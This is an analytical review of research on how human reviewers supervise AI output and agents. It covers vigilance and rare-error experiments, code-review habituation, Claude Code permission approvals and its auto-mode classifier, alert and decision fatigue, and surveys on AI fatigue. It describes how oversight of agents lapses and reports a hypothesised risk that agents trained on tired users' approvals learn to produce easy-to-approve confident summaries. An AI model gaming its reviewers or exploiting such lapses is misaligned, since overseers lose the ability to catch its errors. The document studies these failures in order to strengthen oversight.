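Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied a task closer to supervising AI. Forty people operated a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

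After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring a system whose reliability changed. The researchers called this complacency. It disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently regardless of the system's reliability.

Fatigue or boredom alone does not easily explain this result, because people monitored the automation well when they had nothing else to do, which should have been the most boring condition. More likely, busy people moved their attention to the tasks that visibly needed it and had no reason to move it back while the automation behaved as usual. That can be a sensible way to divide attention when failures are rare and minor. It also means that a reviewer who answers messages while an agent works may miss problems they would catch if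 supervising the agent were their only job.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, reports that both experts and novices become complacent and that simple practice does not cure it. It also describes automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or act on bad advice. According to the review, training and instructions do not prevent this bias, which occurs in teams as well as individuals. The review covers older decision aids, which offered much less explanation than current AI systems do, but a persuasive explanation is unlikely to make people more watchful.

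### Rare errors and better AI

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered, overlapping images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Wolfe and other colleagues later found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

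How often a target appears also affects whether people spot it. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see. If the pattern applies to reviewing AI output, a reviewer could be good at catching an AI system's common arithmetic errors and still miss the one draft in a thousand that cites a repealed law.

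Better AI therefore makes reviewers more likely to miss each remaining error, and signal detection theory shows that this can happen even when they are careful. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 considers a missed error 19 times as bad as a needless flag. When 5% of drafts are wrong, sound drafts outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1. This exactly offsets the greater harm of a missed error, so a neutral criterion is best and catches 84% of errors. If the AI improves until only 1% of drafts are wrong, most flags under that criterion would be needless, so the criterion that minimises total harm shifts by about 0.8 towards approval and the reviewer catches only 57% of errors.

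The total number of missed errors still falls when the tool improves, in this example from about 8 to about 4 per 1,000 drafts. The same is true of Wolfe and colleagues' percentages, since missing 30% of 10 targets leaves 3 undetected, while missing 7% of 500 leaves 35. A better tool becomes more dangerous only if something else also changes, for example if an employer gives it riskier decisions because of its good record.

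Some misses of rare targets are probably slips in responding rather than failures to see the target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep answering "absent" may get into the habit of pressing that button too quickly. An undo button might let reviewers correct the slips they notice.

### Long sessions with AI

Few recent experiments have followed people as they check AI output for hours. The closest is an experiment on learning to defer, *Too Much of the Same*. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify galaxies as smooth or not smooth in 150 images that an AI system had deferred. Smooth galaxies made up 90% of the images for one group, 10% for another and 50% for a third.

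Accuracy did not change significantly over the session in any group. This is weak evidence against fatigue because the researchers set the number of images at a level they thought would not tire people. Participants also saw no AI answers, so they could not become complacent about them.

Unexpectedly, people were least accurate on whichever kind of galaxy was common, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time when most galaxies were smooth, 72% when half were and 79% when few were. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people who had given the same answer many times in a row felt that a different one was due. In the unbalanced groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

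Participants' expectations may explain the conflict with the earlier research. Pesenti and colleagues did not tell their participants how common each kind of galaxy was, or give them feedback from which to learn it. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in each set of images before they judged it. When the proportion was 10%, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A reviewer who knows that an AI tool is 99% accurate may therefore approve its drafts too readily, while one who does not know its accuracy may start objecting to sound drafts after a long run of approvals.

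### Breaks and changes of task

Breaks improved performance even in the earliest vigilance experiments. In 1958 H. M. Jenkins asked people to watch a clock-like device while responding to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer signals and responded more slowly as the session went on. Both changes were much smaller among people who had a 30-second interruption every five minutes. In another 1958 experiment, reactions sped up after an interruption 40 minutes into the task, and a longer interruption helped more.

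A 30-second break after every five minutes of work would take up about 11 minutes of a benefits officer's two-hour session, enough time for nearly two full checks. The breaks would be worthwhile only if the officer caught more errors in the remaining time. The clock tests cannot show whether this would happen, partly because reviewing is less continuous than the tests. An officer who finishes a file, fetches another and talks to a colleague already has interruptions.

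There is less evidence about switching tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes, but does not test, that people who oversee AI agents should have enforced breaks, rotate between tasks or between working with and without AI, and share long jobs in shifts. Rotation could interrupt a dull watch much as Mackworth's telephone call did. Rotating in the middle of a complicated case could also do harm, since the reviewer would lose track of what they were holding in working memory. Rotating between cases avoids that problem. Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency when people did two jobs at once, which is a different arrangement from rotation.

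### Inserting known errors

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an employer could plant more of them. Airport security in many countries already does something similar. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then displays a message to screeners who spot them saying the threat was fictitious. The practice is mainly meant to train and monitor staff, but it might also keep them alert.

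In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. In some blocks, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials among 250 ordinary ones. Each extra trial contained a T, which the software circled after the student answered. With these extra trials, students detected more of the Ts in the ordinary ones. A burst of extra trials halfway through, half of them with a T, worked about as well.

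In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O. Detection improved most for a letter that appeared in all the planted trials and did not improve for a letter that appeared in none. A third experiment, with 32 students, used eye tracking to find out why. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, but students did not inspect significantly more of the display before giving up. They looked earlier at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the planted trials. A fourth experiment suggested that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, rather than through feedback alone.

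Becker and colleagues argue that students became better at finding targets, not just readier to report them, because false alarms did not increase. This argument needs caution, for the reason Thomson and colleagues gave. If students began with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and being readier to report targets alone raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, false alarms would rise by less than one percentage point. A small experiment could easily miss that increase. The eye movements are better evidence, since students more often looked directly at the target.

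Epping and colleagues found a clearer trade-off among 290 people who labelled images of blood cells in online contests. A third of the images had known answers, and people got immediate feedback on these. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the remaining images. When they also made up 20% of the known images, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the others. When half the known images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. This looks like a shift in the criterion, which is useful when missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm.

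The researchers also tried correcting the answers afterwards. Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and they used the images with known answers to adjust probabilities that were systematically too low. When they pooled nine people's judgements for each image and did not add the extra cancerous examples, misses fell from 28% for yes-or-no answers to about 9% for adjusted probabilities. False alarms rose, but only to around 3%. An employer could apply the same correction to reviewers' confidence ratings, and it would not require reviewers to be more alert.

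Adding more reviewers without such a correction may not help much. In the students' experiment, when 10% of the cells were cancerous, a majority vote of seven people missed more cancerous cells than the average individual did, because most people made the same mistake.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven ways that Wolfe and colleagues later tried to help people find rare targets, including adding a second searcher and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Forcing slower responses did not help, which suggests that a compulsory wait, one of the forms of cognitive forcing that Buçinca and colleagues tested, would not by itself help people catch rare errors. The evidence on second searchers is mixed, but in medicine they may still be a better choice than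 inserting known cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Planted errors also take time. At the rate Becker and colleagues used, the benefits officer would get 12 faulty drafts on top of the 60 real ones. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 24 minutes of a two-hour session. The errors would have to resemble the AI system's real mistakes, and somebody would have to update them whenever a new version made different ones. The software would also have to remove every planted draft, including those the officer approved, before it reached a claimant.

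## Records of human review in real workplaces

Workplace logs can cover months of decisions with real consequences, while experiments rarely follow a reviewer for longer than an afternoon. The main weakness of the logs is that they seldom record which approved outputs were wrong.

### Seven months of code reviews

On shared software projects, a programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which someone else reviews before it joins the main code. AI coding agents now submit pull requests too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people review AI-written pull requests less strictly as they gain experience. (A different Yu and colleagues measured expected time savings.) The data come from popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and cover 207 days in 2025. The analysis covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed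 at least ten such pull requests.

| Measure | First tenth of a reviewer's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Half of these reviewers did 17 reviews or fewer, so a tenth of their record is only one or two reviews. Comparing the first and second halves of each record gives a better picture of the typical reviewer. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, a smaller change but too consistent to be chance. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

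The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict, and their share fell from about 61% to 52%. Much of the rise in approvals may therefore come from people who used to comment without giving a verdict and later started giving one.

Approval rates rose for AI-written changes but fell for human-written ones. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of AI-written changes and 37.8% of human-written ones. By June, the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for AI-written changes. These figures compare whole groups because too few people had enough reviews in both periods to compare individually. The mix of work may also have shifted. If programmers gave more routine jobs to agents, the changes they still wrote themselves would have been harder to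 approve.

The researchers also estimated how approval varied with each person's experience and with the date. Experience predicted approval, while the date hardly did. However, each person's experience grows over time, so the two effects are hard to separate with 17 reviews.

### Earned trust, backlog or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually sound. They may have approved more because work was piling up. Or they may have become habituated and started approving by reflex.

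The backlog explanation has some support, since the median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. But reviewers who took longer were not clearly more likely to approve. Those hours also include time when nobody was looking at the code, so they don't measure how fast people read. Even accurate reading times can be hard to interpret. The clinician in the chest X-ray data took longer with AI than without it, which could be due to careful checking or just to having an extra display to deal with.

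Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because reviewers commented less as they approved more. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with a steady approval rate wrote about as many as before. On this reasoning, reviewers who had simply come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely.

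Comments mostly record a reviewer's objections. Someone who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has little to write, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved even though the median pull request did not get smaller. If the reviewers were also instructing the agents, they may have learned which jobs to give them and got better code as a result. Code quality would then rise with a reviewer's experience, and comments would fall even if habituation had not reduced scrutiny.

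Approval rates are hard to interpret without a measure of the quality of the changes under review. Suppose a careful reviewer approves 80% of sound changes and 5% of faulty ones, while a laxer reviewer approves 90% and 22%.

| Situation, per 100 pull requests | Sound changes submitted | Total approved | Faulty changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early reviews, careful reviewer | 30 | 27.5 | 3.5 |
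| Later reviews, better code, same care | 50 | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| Later reviews, same code, less care | 30 | 42.4 | 15.4 |

The approval rate rises by about the same amount in the last two rows, but the project accepts six times as many faulty changes in one as in the other. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would need to know how many approved changes later caused bugs, or ask a second reviewer to recheck a random sample. Without such checks, earned trust explains the figures about as well as habituation does.

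### Permission requests from a coding agent

A coding agent can also ask for approval before it edits a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before a longer task.

A perfectly careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so a 97% approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness. The comparison with plans does not prove carelessness either. People often reject a plan because they want something different, while a routine command to list files gives them nothing to disagree with.

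A test with a known error is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and told them they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

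This is the closest evidence so far that people approve an AI agent's actions less carefully as a session goes on. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files were at risk. If the people who reached 50 requests had been the fastest clickers all along, that would explain part of the decline. The decline could also come from fatigue, habituation or a reasonable expectation that the next request would be as harmless as the last 50.

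Anthropic published the test to support a product change. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans have run in "auto mode", in which software reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The software blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw, including 800 that testers approved. Testers blocked only six that the software allowed. Software that blocked everything would score 100%, so the 89% should be judged alongside the rate of needless blocks. One customer reports at least one block in about 10% of sessions, which suggests that the software lets most work through. The developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

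Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the overall risk of either mode.

Many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

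### Less supervision or a different style

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages.)

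Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would suit people who can recognize problems. New users who approve every action have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing an action. The rise in interruptions therefore does not show that total supervision stayed constant. Showing that would require counting both refusals and interruptions for new and experienced users.

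Users also interrupt for different reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had what they needed. If only the first group counts as oversight, the rate falls from 9% of turns to about 3%, although the mix of reasons may differ between new and experienced users.

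Experienced users are also a selected group, since people who disliked the agent or had a bad accident with it probably stopped before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Claude Code sometimes stops to ask the user a clarifying question. It does this more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and on the hardest tasks it asks more often than users interrupt it. These questions help only if the agent recognises its own uncertainty, so a user who relies on them would get no warning of a confident mistake.

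### Clinical alerts

Hospitals had a version of approval fatigue before AI agents. Clinical software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review which found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Clinicians who override an alert and people who approve an agent's request both pick the quickest way back to work, but overriding rejects the software's advice and approving accepts it. Alert fatigue therefore leads to underreliance, and approval fatigue to overreliance.

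Ancker and colleagues analysed about 1.6 million alerts that 112 primary-care clinicians in the New York area received between 2010 and 2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders about recommended care and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

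If a clinician with three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them, a similar clinician with four would accept about 14%. The first would act on 0.6 reminders per visit and the second on 0.56, so the extra reminder would not lead to more being accepted. Clinicians may have room for only a certain amount of extra work in each visit. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference, so the burden seems to come more from the reminders within a visit than from the patient load.

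Repeats made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts. After clinicians overrode a drug alert, they overrode its later repeats 99.9% of the time. That can be sensible, because a doctor who has decided that two drugs are safe together for a patient does not need to decide again every month. The danger is that a repeated alert looks the same even when the patient's condition has changed.

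Ancker and colleagues found little sign of habituation, in which clinicians tune out alerts as they become familiar. Habituation should have made acceptance of a new reminder start high and then fall, but only one of six new reminders followed that pattern. That one was for flu vaccination, which more patients report having had elsewhere as the season goes on. But clinicians who received over 4,000 reminders a year may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before the new ones arrived. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, however, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

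The obvious remedy is to cut alerts. After one hospital system retired irrelevant drug alerts, the override rate among its pharmacists fell from 93% to 86%. The rate could have fallen this much without the pharmacists becoming more attentive. If they accept 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always ignore, they still accept 7, now out of 50, and the override rate is 86%. Removing the useless alerts would still save them time. To show that they read the others more carefully, researchers would have to count how many important warnings the pharmacists heeded before and after.

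People respond to other alarms in a similar way. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. Staff ignored alarms and sometimes switched them off, much as programmers switch off permission checks. The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose.

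Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, asking clinicians for a reason when they override a serious one, and using software to hide alerts that a particular clinician usually ignores. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, each approach has proved feasible at single sites. Hiding ignored alerts is risky because software that learns from a tired doctor's overrides could hide warnings the doctor should have read.

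### Parole hearings and decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions makes later ones worse. Its best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers considered refusal the easier choice for a tired judge because it leaves the prisoner's situation as it is. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2.

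The result depends on whether the cases heard early and late in a session were similar. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed lawyers, a judge and officials, and learned that the order was not random. The board tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their data, prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one.

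That objection weakens the result but probably does not explain all of it. If every prisoner with a lawyer went first, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, a much smaller drop than the reported one from 65% to nearly zero. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show that the effect had been overestimated. Favourable rulings take longer, so part of the pattern could arise if judges avoid starting long cases just before a break. Judges would have to guess how long the next case would take, but Danziger and colleagues report that the judges saw no details until the prisoner appeared. A psychologist writing in Nautilus dismisses the finding, arguing that the effect is too large to have any psychological cause.

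*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar but weaker pattern in newer data from the same parole boards. Neither lawyers nor planned session lengths accounted for most of it. Two of the four authors also worked on the original study, so an independent team has yet to confirm the result. Judges may become harsher between breaks, but the original figures are a poor guide to how much. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) objects that writers on law nevertheless use the "hungry judge" to argue for giving courts AI tools.

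### Nurses at the end of a shift

A better test comes from a Swedish telephone line where nurses rate how urgently callers need care. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) chose their analysis before obtaining records of 231,076 calls to 174 nurses. They expected tired nurses to give their usual ratings more often and to rate calls as more urgent out of caution.

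Early in the afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just arrived. The software assigned callers to them more or less at random, so the two groups dealt with similar problems. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. The two groups' ratings hardly differed. The researchers also found no sign of fatigue in the ratings when they compared calls before and after breaks in busy periods.

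In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m. People may call with more serious problems in the evening, when local clinics are closed, so this increase does not by itself show decision fatigue. The comparison between overlapping shifts avoids this problem because the nurses being compared take calls at the same time of day.

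Andersson and colleagues report that their data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the effect they predicted. That ratio overstates the case against small effects because it depends on how large an effect the researchers allowed for in advance. Their model gave most of its weight to effects bigger than the entire five-level urgency scale, so the ratio could favor no effect even if a small one existed. Their estimates are more useful. Morning nurses rated calls 0.07 levels more urgent, and the true difference is probably between zero and 0.15.

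The main tests also used at most 9,648 calls, far fewer than the headline number. The records do not show whether any rating was right. Tired nurses could have overrated some callers and underrated as many others without changing the average. In signal detection terms, the study is good evidence against a large shift in the nurses' criterion, but it could have missed a loss of sensitivity.

Some studies that measured accuracy found a decline. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 forecasts by financial analysts. The forecasts were less accurate when analysts issued many in a day. But analysts may issue the most forecasts on days with a lot of surprising news, when forecasting is harder for anyone.

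None of these people were reviewing AI output. A nurse talks to a new caller every few minutes, which may hold attention better than reading one similar AI draft after another. The Swedish study makes it unlikely that a normal shift of skilled decisions always changes judgement much, so an employer should check some afternoon reviews before assuming they are bad.

### Fatigue and loss of skill

The longest-term worry is that AI makes people worse at supervising it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal while following the agent's rapid plans and actions. Repeated approvals make the person less attentive, and the agent does the work that would otherwise keep their skills in practice. As a result, the person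 is least prepared to step in when the agent fails at something difficult. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's approval counts as a success. The agent could then learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which would make careful review even rarer. They present this as a risk, not as something observed in a deployed agent.

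Their argument combines fatigue and loss of skill, which have different remedies. A tired benefits officer should recover after a night's sleep. A rested officer who has not decided a case by hand for two years may still have forgotten how the rules on housing costs work, and would need practice to relearn them.

An office could distinguish fatigue from lost skill by giving officers a few cases without AI in the morning and late afternoon, and repeating this every few months. Results that drop in the afternoon and recover by morning would suggest fatigue, while morning results that worsen over the months would suggest lost skill. The code-review logs can't be used to distinguish them because they contain no measure of skill, and the analysis orders reviews by experience, not time of day.

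Some of the paper's evidence only weakly supports a lasting decline. It cites a study that measured lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which may only mean that they were doing less of the work at the time. The paper also relies on people's own reports of losing concentration.

The paper disputes the view that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The Claude Code data give some support to the view that people will adapt, because experienced users seem to supervise differently from beginners, but nobody has shown that their way of supervising catches more mistakes.

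### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, and Yu and colleagues suggest some of the same ones. Neither team tested any of them. The nearest tests come from other studies:

| Remedy | Nearest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating reviewers or tasks | None in either paper | Unknown |
| Breaks | Clock tests; Swedish nurses before and after breaks | Detection improved in clock tests; nurses' ratings barely changed |
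| Separating the reviewer from the person who benefits | None in either paper | Unknown |
| Planting known errors | Visual searches; Claude Code testers | Detection improved in searches; the coding test revealed misses but did not try to reduce them |
| Removing useless alerts | Pharmacists' drug alerts | Fewer overrides, possibly through arithmetic alone |
| Software checks on an agent's actions | Claude Code testers | Software blocked 89% of dangerous commands, people 13.6% |

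The most direct evidence is for software checks, though it comes from the company that sells them. If software handles the routine commands, people see fewer requests and may read them more carefully, but they will also get less practice at recognising danger.

Separating roles is harder with agents than with benefits rulings because the programmer who wants a task finished is usually the one approving the agent's actions. Separation would require a second person, which is practical for a change to a payment system but not for every command. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to stop rewarding reviewers for the volume they approve, which costs less than adding a second reviewer but is equally untested.

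Yu and colleagues suggest a second look whenever a reviewer approves many pull requests in a row. With an approval rate of 42%, a run of five would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so it might be worth examining. The same rule would work badly for permission requests. A user who rejects 3% of them has about a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row, so the rule would keep flagging users who had done nothing unusual. Rechecking a random sample of approved work would be slower, but it would measure missed errors directly.

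Records of review time could help too, if they measure how long a person spends on a file and not how long it waits in a queue. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use it to judge performance.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those used to decide who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an office could give its officers these powers without knowing whether they notice mistakes. The Act as passed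 in 2024 applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

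## Surveys and interviews about mental fatigue from AI

Researchers have to ask reviewers whether they felt tired, because logs record only behavior, such as approving more and commenting less.

### The "brain fry" survey

In March 2026, Julie Bedard, Matthew Kropp and colleagues described a widely reported survey in Harvard Business Review. According to *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), a notice from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group, they surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies. They asked whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, which they called "AI brain fry". Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said yes. That is at most 208 people, since some of the 1,488 may not have used AI.

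Some workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches. A finance director who had gone back and forth with an AI tool could no longer tell whether the result made sense and left it until the next day. In Dunya News' *AI causes 'brain fry' at work, researchers warn*, an engineering manager says managing the tools had become harder work than solving the problem. The rate of AI brain fry ranged from 6% in legal jobs to 26% in marketing, according to The Indian Express' *'AI brain fry'*, though each job group was only a fraction of the sample.

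The question asked whether respondents had ever felt mental fatigue from AI, so one bad afternoon counts the same as daily exhaustion. It also named AI as the cause, so respondents had to decide whether AI or the rest of the job had tired them. Someone who spent a long day on a deadline with a chatbot open could honestly answer yes or no.

The researchers also compared several pairs of groups. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives the figures for oversight, and Search Engine Journal gives those for burnout and decision fatigue:

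| Groups compared | What workers reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| High and low oversight of AI | Mental effort | 14% higher with high oversight |
| High and low oversight of AI | Mental fatigue | 12% higher |
| High and low oversight of AI | Information overload | 19% higher |
| With and without brain fry | Decision fatigue | 33% higher with brain fry |
| With and without brain fry | Minor errors | 11% higher |
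| With and without brain fry | Major errors | 39% higher |
| With and without brain fry | Active intention to quit | 34% of workers, compared with 25% |
| AI replaces routine tasks, or does not | Burnout | 15% lower where it does |

Except for the intention to quit, these figures are differences in average scores, and some reporters misread them. The Indian Express wrote that workers with brain fry were 39% more likely to make major mistakes, and ITPro wrote that a third of these workers had decision fatigue.

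A percentage difference between scores also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose one group averages 1.3 and another 1.8 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5. The second score is 38% higher. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4, the averages would be 0.3 and 0.8, and the second would be 167% higher. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many extra mistakes anyone made.

In contrast to the oversight results, workers who used AI to replace routine tasks had lower burnout scores, but their mental fatigue was no lower. The researchers explain that burnout questions mostly cover physical and emotional distress, while mental fatigue comes from overstretching attention and working memory.

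People also reported higher productivity with a second AI tool and a smaller gain with a third, but those with four or more reported lower productivity. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) also notes this pattern. Switching between tools may explain the lower productivity. It is also possible that people with complicated jobs need more tools, or that people who are struggling keep trying new ones.

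Mental fatigue from AI also seems to depend on the employer. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports less mental fatigue among workers whose managers made time for questions about AI, and more among those who believed their company expected extra output because of AI. Some of the fatigue attributed to AI may therefore come from pressure to produce more.

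### Why the survey cannot show that supervising AI causes errors

In CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*, Bedard said that intensive oversight of AI causes exhaustion. According to BCG's notice, brain fry can also increase errors. A survey taken only once per person cannot establish either causal claim.

The error scores compare workers with and without brain fry, while the fatigue scores compare workers with high and low oversight of AI. Together, these results do not show that workers who oversee AI closely make more errors. If oversight and fatigue had a correlation of 0.3, and fatigue and errors did too, the correlation between oversight and errors could still be anywhere from −0.82 to 1.

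Even a direct correlation between supervising AI and making errors could come from something else, such as how busy people are. In a hypothetical group of 200 workers, half have busy jobs. The busy workers make six errors a month and the others make two, whether or not they supervise AI. If 70 of the busy workers supervise AI closely but only 30 of the others do, the close supervisors will average 4.8 errors a month and everyone else 3.2. The close supervisors' average is 50% higher only because more of them have busy jobs.

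It is also unknown whether the fatigue or the errors came first. A worker who has made a serious mistake may start supervising the AI more closely and find that tiring. Close checking can also reveal mistakes that a less careful colleague would miss. Because the same person rated both fatigue and errors, a gloomy or self-critical mood could raise both scores.

An employer could test the claim by randomly assigning some staff to supervise more AI work for a few weeks, then rechecking everyone's files and counting the errors.

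### Less effort on individual tasks

People tend to give a more favourable account when they describe particular tasks. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a study by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 usable examples and said whether AI had changed the effort of six kinds of thinking:

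| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 4% |
| Understanding and organising ideas | 79% | 5% |
| Solving problems | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking down a problem | 72% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Evaluating quality | 55% | 16% |

Evaluation is the closest of these to a reviewer's job, and AI saved effort on it least often. People spent less time gathering information but had to verify what the AI gave them. One lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws lost time checking its answers because ChatGPT tended to make things up to support his argument.

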